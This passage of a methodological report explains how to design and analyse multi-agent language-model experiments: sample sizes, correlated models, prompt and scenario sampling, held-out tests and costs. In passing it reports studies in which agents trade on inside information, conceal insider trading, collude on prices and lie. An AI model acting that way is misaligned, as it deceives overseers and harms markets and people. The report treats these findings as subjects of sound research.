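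A preference for publishing positive results would add to the problem. Suppose teams are less safe than single agents in half of all tasks and safer in the other half. If ten research groups each try one task and publish only when the team is less safe, about five papers will appear, all reporting that teams are less safe. The papers here do include failed remedies and results that were not significant, which suggests that few awkward findings within each study were left out. Readers still cannot know how many tasks other researchers tried and dropped.

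The evidence also comes from few sources. The Anthropic Fellows Program supported both team studies, and Anthropic ran the market. The trading firm, the two team studies and the market each involved a different job and a different set of models, and no model was used in all four. Nobody has reported whether Claude or GPT agents trade on inside information more often in a group, or whether Llama and Gemma teams build less safe software than single agents. Even if a result held in every model tested, that would not establish that it holds in nearly all models.

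## How many independent observations a study contains

In the simulated trading firm, seven models each played the three-agent version 2,000 times. One could count this as 42,000 agents, 14,000 runs, seven models, two base families (Llama and Gemma) or one scenario. All of these counts are correct, but they support different claims. A claim about AI agents in general rests on only seven models and one scenario.

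### One group of agents counts once

Agents in a group react to one another, so their actions aren't independent observations. The naming game is the extreme case. Once 24 agents have settled on the letter M, all of them will answer M when asked for a letter. A researcher who wants to know how often M wins therefore gets only one observation from the whole population.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether conversation also changes agents in ways unrelated to its topic. Each group had eight copies of one Qwen3 model with the same prompt and settings. The copies differed only in a private brief. Four got one version and four got another. Over 30 rounds, the agents discussed how to divide a budget, talking only to agents with the same brief. Before and after the discussion, each agent filled in a ten-question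 personality questionnaire that scores five traits from 1 to 5. The researchers added up the sizes of the changes in the five scores, ignoring their direction, and called the total "drift".

Some groups received the briefs but never talked. In others, each agent wrote out its reasoning alone for 30 rounds, using as many model calls as the agents that talked.

| What the agents did | Runs per scenario | Average drift, community grant | Average drift, workplace budget |
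|---|---|---|---|
| Read a brief and talked | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Read a brief and wrote alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Read a brief only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Thirty rounds of conversation raised drift by about 0.92 in one scenario and 0.91 in the other, or roughly 0.18 points per trait. Writing alone produced about three quarters of that increase, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. So identical copies do drift, but much of the drift may come from accumulating text rather than from the other agents.

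Drift also doesn't show by itself that agents in the same group resemble one another. The usual measure of resemblance is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, the share of the variation between agents that comes from differences between groups. With $m$ agents per group, one divides the number of agents by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

to find how many independent agents would carry as much information. If $\rho$ is 0, eight agents count as eight, and if it is 1, they count as one.

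Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations of only −0.08 and 0.03 for the agents that talked. The largest value, 0.13, came from agents that had read a brief and never talked. It gives a design effect of 1.91, which makes 40 agents equivalent to 21 independent ones. By this measure, the agents that talked were close to independent, which fits poorly with the paper's title. But the measure covers only how far agents drifted, not in which direction, so two agents that both become more extraverted can score the same as two that move in opposite directions. The researchers also compared wording and found that agents that talked to one another used increasingly similar words, while agents that wrote alone did not.

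Counting each group once is still the right default, because a researcher can't know beforehand that the correlation for a particular outcome will be small. In the workplace scenario, Zheng and colleagues also compared groups that had briefs and conversation with groups that had neither. The p-value for the difference in drift is 0.002 if each agent counts as an observation and 0.055 if each group does. The main result holds when each group counts once. In the grant scenario, all eight groups that talked drifted more than any of the five that had only read a brief. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 groups into eight and five is that extreme, so the p-value is about 0.0008.

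### Averaging over models, prompts, scenarios and runs

Treating each run as one observation solves only part of the problem, since all the runs may use the same model and prompt. Suppose a team tests every combination of $n_m$ models, $n_p$ prompts and $n_s$ scenarios, repeats each combination $n_r$ times, and averages everything. If the models, prompts and scenarios are random samples from larger populations, the variance of that average is

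$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = {} & \frac{\sigma_m^2}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} \\ & +\frac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_m n_p}+\frac{\sigma_{ms}^2}{n_m n_s}+\frac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p n_s}+\frac{\sigma_{mps}^2}{n_m n_p n_s} \\ & +\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_m n_p n_s n_r}.\end{aligned}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the team's average and the true one. The terms have the following meanings:

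- $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models. Some models cooperate more than others whatever the prompt or scenario.
- $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances between prompts and between scenarios. A wording or a cover story can raise cooperation in every model.
- The terms with two or three letters are interactions. The bullet-list persona, for example, lowered cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 75 points and between DeepSeek V3.2 agents by 1 point, which adds to $\sigma_{mp}^2$.
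- $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between runs that use the same model, prompt and scenario.

The number of runs, $n_r$, appears only in the last term. Repeating an experiment a million times makes that term negligible but doesn't change the other seven.

The twelve-model audit by Bin Tareaf shows how large the first term can be. Average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had a standard deviation of 0.36 between models. Qwen3-14B cooperated 85 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, so 30 runs pin down its own rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. As an estimate for models in general, the same 85 percent has a standard error of 36 points, and more runs would not reduce it. With twelve unrelated models, the standard error is

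$$\frac{0.36}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.10.$$

Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take $(0.36/0.05)^2$, or about 52 models. The true spread between models may be larger or smaller than in this sample, but a rate between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 100 unrelated models would always be enough. These figures cover only the variation between models. All twelve models received the same standard prompt, and adding more models would not average out its effect.

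The average can also mislead when a few models behave very differently from the rest. The twelve models cooperated in 78 percent of rounds on average, but ten cooperated in at least 73 percent, five of them in every round, and the other two cooperated in 0 and 7 percent. The usual 95 percent interval for the average runs from 55 to 101 percent, although cooperation can't exceed 100 percent. Reporting that two of the twelve models rarely cooperated is more informative. If the models were a random sample, this result would be compatible with anywhere from 2 to 48 percent of all models rarely cooperating.

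Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) estimated several of these terms for a single-agent task in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave twelve models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt. They then counted the ideas and scored their originality.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
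|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated responses to the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

With the originality figures, if a team collects 100 responses from one model with one prompt, the error variance of their average is 90 percent of the total variance. If the team instead collects one response from each combination of ten models and ten prompts, also 100 responses, the error variance is 8 percent of the total. The two columns differ a lot even though they describe the same responses, so a team can't assume that shares measured for one outcome apply to another. Some of the prompts also added instructions, such as a creative persona, so rewording alone would probably account for less than 36 percent of the variance.

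Most multi-agent experiments don't allow such a breakdown, because they use only one scenario or change one thing at a time. Bin Tareaf tested many prompt changes but never two together, so the audit can't show whether, for example, a table persona matters more when the order of the two actions is also reversed.

### Models as a sample or as the whole set

The formula comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They wanted to measure how much a student's exam result depends on which questions and examiners the student happens to get. Each such source of variation is called a facet. A researcher first estimates the variance from each facet, then uses the estimates to predict how reliable a score would be with more questions or examiners.

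Kishore's tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that grade texts. Its data are artificial, with variances Kishore chose, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models. In the data, three models grade 120 written requests by learners of English, five times with each of four prompts. When one model grades repeatedly with one prompt, its grades agree closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.94. If differences between acceptable models and prompts also count as error, the reliability of a single grade is only 0.74. Grading five times with the same model and prompt raises it to 0.78, while grading four times, with two models and two prompts, raises it to 0.88.

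The calculation treats models as a random factor, meaning that the tested models are a sample from a larger population. A factor is fixed if its tested values are the only ones of interest. Confusing the two is an old mistake in psychology. Suppose researchers compare how fast people read nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. If they treat the readers as a sample but the 40 words as the whole language, a significant result shows only that new readers would probably react to the same 40 words in the same way, and the result could disappear with other words. Clark described this error in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the argument to a mathematics benchmark for language models.

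Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation between readers or between words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. A test meant to give false positives 5 percent of the time would then give them at least half the time.

Treating models as fixed causes the same problem. Suppose a team wants to know whether reasoning models cooperate less than conventional ones, and runs one model of each kind 30 times. Among the twelve models in Bin Tareaf's audit, about 40 of the 66 possible pairs differ by more than 10 points, and with 30 runs per model a difference that large would usually be statistically significant. The team would therefore probably find a significant difference between its two models even if reasoning had no effect on cooperation.

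Models should be a fixed factor when the claim is about the models tested. A company choosing between three models, or a regulator investigating one product, doesn't need to know how an average model behaves. Models are also fixed for the claim that a widely used model can conceal insider trading. In these cases the $\sigma_m^2/n_m$ term drops out, the differences between the models become part of the result, and additional runs are useful. In the tutorial's example with four prompts and three models, treating the models as fixed raises reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore adds that the higher figure is valid only for claims about those three models.

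A second reason to treat models as fixed is that a study may include too few of them. In the tutorial, the estimated variance between the three models' average grades is 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A team with three models therefore knows very little about how much a fourth might differ, and should limit its conclusions to the three it tested.

For a claim about an effect to extend to other models, the analysis has to let the effect itself vary between models. Labelling models as random in the software doesn't always do this. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how conversation memory affects one kind of hallucination in six models. Its main analysis treated the models as fixed. A second analysis treated them as random and again found a large effect of memory, but it allowed only the models' overall hallucination rates to vary. It assumed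 that memory had the same effect in all six, apart from chance, so its narrow interval for that effect doesn't cover a seventh model in which memory works differently.

The distinction applies to prompts and scenarios too. A study of one company's customer-service prompt can treat the prompt as fixed. A study that invents a fishery to learn about shared resources is presumably meant to apply to other shared resources, but with one fishery it can't estimate how much results vary among them.

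### Why related models count for less

The calculation for twelve models assumed that they were unrelated. Models from one family often share training data, methods and sometimes the same base model, so they may differ from the average model in the same direction. If all models have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between models $i$ and $j$, the variance of their average is

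$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho_{ij}.$$

With $n$ unrelated models it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of models is the number of unrelated models that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_i\sum_j\rho_{ij}}.$$

Seven of the audit's twelve models are Qwen models, and the other five come from different families. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within the Qwen family and 0 otherwise. Each model has a correlation of 1 with itself, which contributes 12 to the sum. The seven Qwen models form 42 ordered pairs, which contribute another 21. The effective number is therefore

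$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{144}{12+21}=\frac{144}{33}\approx 4.4,$$

and the standard error of average cooperation is 0.17 instead of 0.10. DeepSeek also built its 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill on a Qwen model. Counting it as an eighth member of the family lowers the effective number to 3.6.

Much of this loss comes from giving the large family too much weight. Averaging the seven Qwen models first, then giving each of the six families equal weight, raises the effective number from 4.4 to about 6.5. The result then describes the average family rather than the average model, which may be closer to what the researcher wants.

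The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the cooperation data don't support it. Cooperation rates among the seven Qwen models ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for all twelve models. On this outcome, the Qwen models hardly seem more alike than unrelated models, so the effective number could be closer to twelve. In Affonso's games, cooperation also varied widely among OpenAI's models and among Google's.

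Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99 percent, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so the best current models may be less varied than one would expect from the number of companies that make them.

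More recent studies also point to shared errors between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but on too few questions to be sure.

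Choosing models from different families makes a study's observations only slightly more independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activity of 15 open models. The average correlation between the classifiers' errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At these correlations, nine models are equivalent to 2.3 independent models if they all come from the same family and 2.9 if they all come from different families.

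Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated an effective number directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18.$$

Even an unlimited number of such models would provide only as much information as $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

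Using Kohli's 0.391 in the earlier calculation for cooperation would be a mistake, because it measures whether models fail on the same questions, while the earlier $\rho$ measures whether related models have similar cooperation rates. In the variance formula, a question that misleads every model contributes to the prompt or scenario terms, which don't shrink as the number of models grows.

Shared errors matter especially when researchers use agents as stand-ins for people, because agreement between models may be mistaken for accuracy. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of trained human raters. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 percent of the mismatch between the models' ratings and how much the pupils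 learned, so a team that tried several models would have found much the same mismatch with each.

Mixed groups overlap in another way, because they share models. Lee's six mixed pairs came from only four models, so each model appears in three pairs. If GPT-5 nano is unusually unstable, it affects half of the pairs. The 120 runs cover six combinations but only four models, and adding a fifth model could change the results considerably.

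### When every tested model shows the effect

Researchers often support a general claim by reporting that every model they tested showed the effect. Suppose a share $q$ of all models shows it. The probability that $k$ models drawn at random all show it is $q^k$. The data rule out a value of $q$ at 95 percent confidence if this probability is below 5 percent, so the lowest share that remains plausible is

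$$q=0.05^{1/k}.$$

If all eight models show the effect, the researcher can conclude that at least about 69 percent of models do, so almost a third may not.

| Models tested, all showing the effect | Share of all models that must show it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | at least 47% |
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 7 | at least 65% |
| 8 | at least 69% |
| 13 | at least 79% |
| 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 | at least 95% |

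To support the claim that at least 95 percent of models show an effect, a researcher must test 59 models and find it in all of them. If one model doesn't show it, the researcher needs 93 models in total. None of the multi-agent experiments described so far tested nearly that many. The naming game produced conventions in all four of the original models, the clinic favoured a shared agent in all five, and messages about price fixing appeared with all 13 models in the forum post's auction.

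These figures fall further when the models are related. All seven models in the trading firm traded improperly more often in teams, which would support a share of 65 percent if they were independent draws. But they come from only two base families. If models in the same family always behaved alike in this respect, the study would contain only two independent draws and would support a share of 22 percent. The increase was similar in size within each family, which suggests that the right figure is closer to 22 percent than to 65.

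The table also leaves out the uncertainty in each model's result. Zheng and colleagues repeated their comparison on five other models, with three runs per condition in each of two scenarios. Conversation increased drift in all five when they averaged the scenarios. The increase ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini to 3.13 for a smaller Qwen model. When they later gave GPT-4.1-mini more runs, the increase was 0.11 in one scenario and 0.003 in the other, neither significantly different from zero. Finding an increase in all five models is good evidence against the idea that conversation is as likely to reduce drift as to increase it, but much weaker evidence that nearly all models drift more when they talk, because GPT-4.1-mini may not.

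All of these calculations require random draws, and no study of AI agents has drawn its models at random. There is no complete list to draw from, because companies keep some models unreleased and withdraw others, and the models that will matter most to a reader in two years don't exist yet. Researchers instead use models that they can afford and are able to run. Bin Tareaf picked models that fit on one consumer graphics card, Lee chose each company's cheapest model, and Fish and colleagues first looked for a model that could set prices competently. Selecting for pricing skill can affect the result directly if that skill also makes a model more likely to collude.

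Even with a complete list, researchers would have to decide which models belong on it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied how reliably a single language model can score other systems' answers on the benchmark MT-Bench. If the possible judges were six current models, reliability could reach at most 0.798, however many questions the judge scored. Adding three more, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, lowered that limit to 0.600. A claim about "AI agents" could likewise refer to every model anyone can download, to the few that handle most of the world's use, or to whatever companies will deploy next year, and the share of models that collude or cooperate may be different in each group.

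A set of models chosen to be very different may be more informative than a random sample of the same size, which could by chance consist mostly of near-copies. But the 69 percent for eight models doesn't apply to a chosen set, and the correct figure can't be calculated without knowing how the choice relates to the behaviour being studied.

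## How to sample models, prompts and scenarios for each kind of claim

No study can test AI agents with every model, wording and scenario, so researchers must decide how much variety each claim needs. Two papers from 2026 propose standards for this. Ye and colleagues base the amount of testing on what a researcher wants to claim, while Bin Tareaf grades a finding by the tests it has passed.

### Two published standards

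Ye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. An exploratory claim suggests that something might happen and deserves further study. It needs only enough testing to show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A mechanism claim explains why something happens, for instance that echo chambers form because like-minded people follow one another. Researchers who make such a claim should also vary the agents' descriptions, their memory, the rules of interaction and the way they measure the outcome. A policy claim predicts what an intervention would do, and it needs the most testing because readers may treat a simulated effect as a forecast.

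On their audit card, researchers state the claim, list the changes they will test and decide which ought to matter. Before looking at any results, they fix the models, the number of runs and the criterion for whether the claim survives. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect and give a verdict. A claim is "robust" if it survives, "scope-limited" if it holds only under some relevant conditions, "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on an incidental choice, and otherwise "inconclusive".

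Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own GPT-5.2 results. They called stable cooperation implementation-sensitive because a bullet list ended most of it. More frequent activity had no significant effect on echo chambers, but they warned that this did not prove robustness because they had tested only two levels of activity.

The card does not specify how many models, wordings or runs are enough, so two teams could reach different verdicts from the same data. It also leaves researchers to decide which changes ought to matter. It is important that they decide this in advance, because otherwise a team could defend a fragile finding by declaring afterwards that the change that undermined it was relevant.

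Bin Tareaf sets more specific criteria for three kinds of finding. An "exploratory" finding holds under standard conditions in at least one model. For a "robust" finding, the effect must also keep its direction in at least 80 percent of the tested conditions in at least three model families, and it must not reverse when the payoffs change so that the usual behaviour is no longer advantageous. A "transferable" finding must also match human data within a margin fixed in advance, and the transcripts must suggest that the agents reached the result in the way people do.

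No finding reached the top grade, and only convention formation reached the middle one. It qualified with exactly three model families: Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 are generations of the same company's models, and if they counted as one family, the finding would not qualify.

The middle grade also has no limit on how many families may fail. The twelve models come from about six families if Qwen counts once. If an effect's direction were random in each of six families but stayed the same across wordings, at least three families would show the expected direction about two times in three. A better rule would also count the families that fail.

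### Whether AI agents have to match people

The top grade makes sense for agents that stand in for people. Bin Tareaf found that first-round contributions to the public good matched human data in eight of eleven models, but last-round contributions matched in none. A researcher who used these agents to predict how human cooperation develops would be misled.

Claims about AI agents as such should not be tested by whether the agents match people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which sets out standards for psychological research on language models, states that a finding should generalize across prompts, tasks, model families and versions. It adds human populations only for research that simulates people. If every model on the market colluded far more than human sellers do, that would be an important general finding about AI agents, but it could never count as "transferable" under a test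 that requires a match with people.

Even the middle grade depends on human data, because Bin Tareaf counts an effect as stable only if it has the same direction as in people. People usually contribute less to a public good over repeated rounds, but contributions rose in seven of the eleven models. Even if contributions rose in every model under every wording, the finding would score zero for stability. The human benchmarks are also narrow, since they come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and three of the seven rest on a single experiment.

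For claims about AI agents themselves, the top grade could instead require successful prediction. Researchers would estimate an effect with one set of models and scenarios, publish a predicted direction and range, and then test the prediction on models, scenarios and partners they had not used before. Checking the transcripts would still help show whether the same process produced the result in different models, but that process would not need to resemble a human one.

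### What each strength of claim needs

| Claim | Smallest reasonable sample | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | One model and one scenario, with a control condition and full records | How common it is |
| The effect has the same direction | Five or six unrelated families, with several wordings and scenarios | Its size, and how many models are exceptions |
| The effect has the same size | Often dozens of unrelated models | What happens outside the tested range |
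| Nearly all models show it | At least 59 random draws from a defined population, or a test of almost the whole population | What models outside that population do |

One sound case is enough to show that something can happen. The researchers should publish the exact model version, prompts and raw outputs, and run a control condition without the suspected cause. They should also read the transcripts for software faults, such as the rule in Bin Tareaf's naming game that replaced unreadable answers with the first name on the list. Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If an agent lies in 1 percent of runs, a team needs 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

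A claim about the direction of an effect needs to be tested in several model families. If the effect were equally likely to go either way in each family, five families would all go in the predicted direction about 3 percent of the time. A team that made no prediction needs six families for the same level of evidence, because it would have counted agreement in either direction. These counts assume that the families are unrelated and that each gives a clear result.

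The size of an effect is much harder to establish. When Ye and colleagues replaced a paragraph with a bullet list, cooperation between two agents fell by about 76, 77, 36 and 1 points in four models. The average fall was 47.5 points, with a standard deviation of 36. With only four models, the usual 95 percent interval for the average runs from a fall of 105 points, which is impossible, to a rise of 10. Estimating the average to within 10 points would take about 50 unrelated models with a similar spread.

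DeepSeek's result was 46 points away from the average, so even a precise average would be a poor guide to the next model's result. Researchers should report every model's result as well as the average. If the results differ this much, researchers can conclude that the size of the effect varies between models without testing 50 of them.

### Which population of models

The main candidates for the population behind a claim about "most models" are all models, frontier models, and models weighted by use.

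The set of all models is the hardest to sample. It includes thousands of modified copies of a few open models, so a random draw would give a popular base model many chances to appear. The set also includes models that nobody would use as agents. Drawing developers first and then one model from each would avoid some of these problems, but it would give an obscure developer the same weight as OpenAI.

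Frontier models are few enough that a team could test almost all of them. Testing them suits questions about dangerous abilities that weaker models lack, but it leaves out the cheap models that companies may prefer for routine work. The set of frontier models also changes with every major release, so a claim about them needs a date.

Weighting by use suits questions about what agents are doing in the economy now. Suppose five models handle 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of all agent work. A team that finds an effect in the first four has covered 90 percent of use without needing a random sample of 59 models. But the team would need to know how much agent work each version does and with which settings, and companies rarely publish those figures.

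How models are used also affects which combinations of models are worth testing. If agents met at random in this example, all four members of a group would run the same model only about 3 percent of the time, so experiments with four copies of one model would describe a rare case. But a company that builds its own team of agents may well use one model throughout, and groups running one model are the right sample for that setting.

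Researchers who report a simple average have also chosen weights, perhaps unintentionally. Tewolde and colleagues point out that their average score assumes a population spread evenly over the tested models. It therefore gives the older GPT-4o as much weight as GPT-5.2, and it gives Gemini 3 Flash twice as much because they included it both with and without reasoning.

### How to draw wordings

A team should write its prompt wordings before it sees any results, partly because choosing them afterwards gives it too much freedom. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a re-analysis of studies that used language models to label texts. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the significant effects by choosing which model and prompt to use.

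Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm, before data collection, that they are equivalent. Almost identical paraphrases will hide sensitivity to wording, and paraphrases that add a new instruction will exaggerate it.

Kishore would vary the format of the answer, while Messing would hold it constant, along with the task, the inserted content and the amount of reasoning. For agents, holding the format constant seems safer, because a new format can produce unreadable answers, and the way the software handles them can look like a change in behaviour. Messing treats a different harness as another version of the prompt, because it changes the system prompt, the tools and the sequence of calls. A team that wants to generalize beyond its own harness should therefore test a second one.

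A small pilot can show what is most worth varying. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the error and the prompt wording for less than 0.5 percent. Using three prompts and three judges cut the error by 49 percent at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. Wording mattered far more in the prisoner's dilemma, so agent researchers should run their own pilot rather than copy these proportions.

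### How to draw scenarios

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of experimental participants, suggests treating a claim as being about a population of scenarios. The scenarios in a study are usually a non-random sample of that population. Researchers tend to pick famous games, which also appear in models' training data.

NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, makes a related distinction for benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. It recommends that evaluators state which one they mean. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set even though the evidence of a difference in the wider universe is weak. Likewise, a result from one fishery applies to that fishery and may not hold in other scenarios.

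A team can define a population of scenarios by listing the dimensions that matter and combining them. Suppose it wants to know whether letting agents talk raises cooperation when individual and group interests conflict. It could combine three structures (taking from a shared stock, paying into a common pot, and dividing a budget), two time horizons (a known or unknown last round) and ten cover stories to get 60 scenarios. It could then test six of them, two drawn at random from each structure. The resulting claim would cover the 60 scenarios, and extending it to auctions or software teams would be a guess.

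### Held-out scenarios and unfamiliar partners

Researchers often adjust their prompts and software until an experiment works. The result may then depend on those adjustments, so the test should use scenarios that played no part in development. Two projects tried this with groups of agents.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built 21 small game worlds and about 85 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error, not for language models. Agents trained with one another in a world and then met unfamiliar partners in the same world. The trained agents were the majority in some tests and the minority in others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that keeping the world familiar isolates the effect of new social situations.

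Many agents did well in training but badly in the tests. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximize the group's reward matched their selfish counterparts during training but performed closer to random play when paired with unfamiliar partners. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game about cleaning a shared river, only agents trained on the group's reward learned to do significantly better than random play.

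Leibo and colleagues also filled whole groups with copies of a single trained agent. In one game, agents from a group that had performed well did poorly in this test because they had learned different jobs. A group can therefore do well even if copies of one member would do poorly together, which is another reason to test both homogeneous and mixed groups.

The Concordia contest applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over prices, organising a strike and choosing a pub with friends. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 held-out ones. These placed the agents in both familiar and unfamiliar roles, as the majority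 or as visitors.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Agents did worse when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with these requirements before the contest began, so they could not fit the labels to the results.

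Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting, which is plausible, but the held-out scenarios may also have been harder. All the agents ran on the small model Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the software around it. The contest therefore sampled software and scenarios but not models, and its scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

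Newer evidence suggests that language models cope better with unfamiliar partners than the agents in Melting Pot did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which trial-and-error learners got much worse with unfamiliar partners while language models did not. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, language models matched or beat the specially trained agents. In the card game *Hanabi*, most language models scored almost nothing, so a change of partner could not lower their scores much. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports record scores with unfamiliar partners in a newer version of *Overcooked* and in the game *Yokai*.

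Partners in these games share a goal. When interests conflict, a new partner can still change the outcome. In the fishery, for example, the stock collapsed when one GPT-4o mini agent joined four GPT-4-turbo agents. Good coordination with new partners is therefore not evidence that a finding about cooperation or collusion will hold for a new mix of agents.

Publishing held-out scenarios lets others check a result, but later models may then be trained on them. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation program that keeps its test data away from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A team studying agents could publish half of its scenarios and give the rest to an independent group for future tests.

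### A design with 2,400 runs

Suppose a team wants to test whether letting agents talk raises cooperation. It uses eight models from eight companies, five prompt wordings and the six scenarios drawn above. It runs each combination ten times, five with talk and five without, which makes $8 \times 5 \times 6 \times 10 = 2{,}400$ runs. Another team does 2,400 runs on one model with one prompt wording and one scenario.

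The comparison depends on how much the effect of talk varies. The next table applies the usual variance formula for a crossed design to invented but plausible standard deviations, in percentage points of cooperation.

| Source of variation | Assumed standard deviation | Error variance, broad study | Error variance, one-model study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 28.1 | 225.0 |
| Scenarios | 15 | 37.5 | 225.0 |
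| Wordings | 5 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Combinations of these | 10 for each of four kinds | 8.3 | 400.0 |
| Chance differences between runs | 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | | 79.6 | 875.7 |

For estimating results across models, wordings and scenarios in general, the broad study has a standard error of 8.9 points and the one-model study has a standard error of 29.6. The one-model study is more precise for the single combination of model, wording and scenario it tested. Its 2,400 runs give a standard error of 0.8 points, while the broad study's ten runs of that combination give 12.6. The one-model study is therefore the better choice for a company that wants to know how its own product behaves.

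The broad study is still not very precise. Its 95 percent interval extends nearly 20 points either way, and further if the eight models are related. More repeats of each combination would barely narrow it. Using 15 scenarios with four runs per combination would take the same 2,400 runs and lower the standard error to 7.3 points. However, it would require writing nine more scenarios and would give less information about how much repeated runs of one combination differ.

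The team also has to choose the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. Other companies' levels are not necessarily comparable, so the team should state a rule, such as using the middle setting each company offers, and test other settings separately. The same page gives the snapshot as "gpt-6-astra", without a date, so the team should record when it made each call and keep the raw outputs.

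For mixed groups, the team can give four agents one model and the fifth agent another. Eight models allow 56 such groups, with each model appearing both as the majority and as the fifth agent's model. The team should also schedule a repeat, here six months later, using the models' successors and any original snapshots still available.

The costs below assume that five agents each make one call per round for 12 rounds. Each call reads 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 300. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so each run costs $2.10. The table applies that price to all eight models.

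| Part of the study | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main study | 2,400 | $5,040 |
| Two other reasoning settings for two models, with one wording | 240 | $504 |
| 56 mixed groups, six scenarios, once with talk and once without | 672 | $1,411 |
| Repeat with the original snapshots, one wording | 480 | $1,008 |
| Repeat with their successors, one wording | 480 | $1,008 |
| Total | 4,272 | $8,971 |

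Other models may cost less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, and OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Reasoning can raise the cost considerably. If agents wrote 3,000 tokens per call instead of 300, the main study would cost about $24,500. OpenAI offers discounts of 30 to 40 percent on some models for requests that can wait two or eight hours. A run of 12 sequential rounds could then take one to four days, but all the runs can proceed at the same time.

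### Safety, cost and retired models

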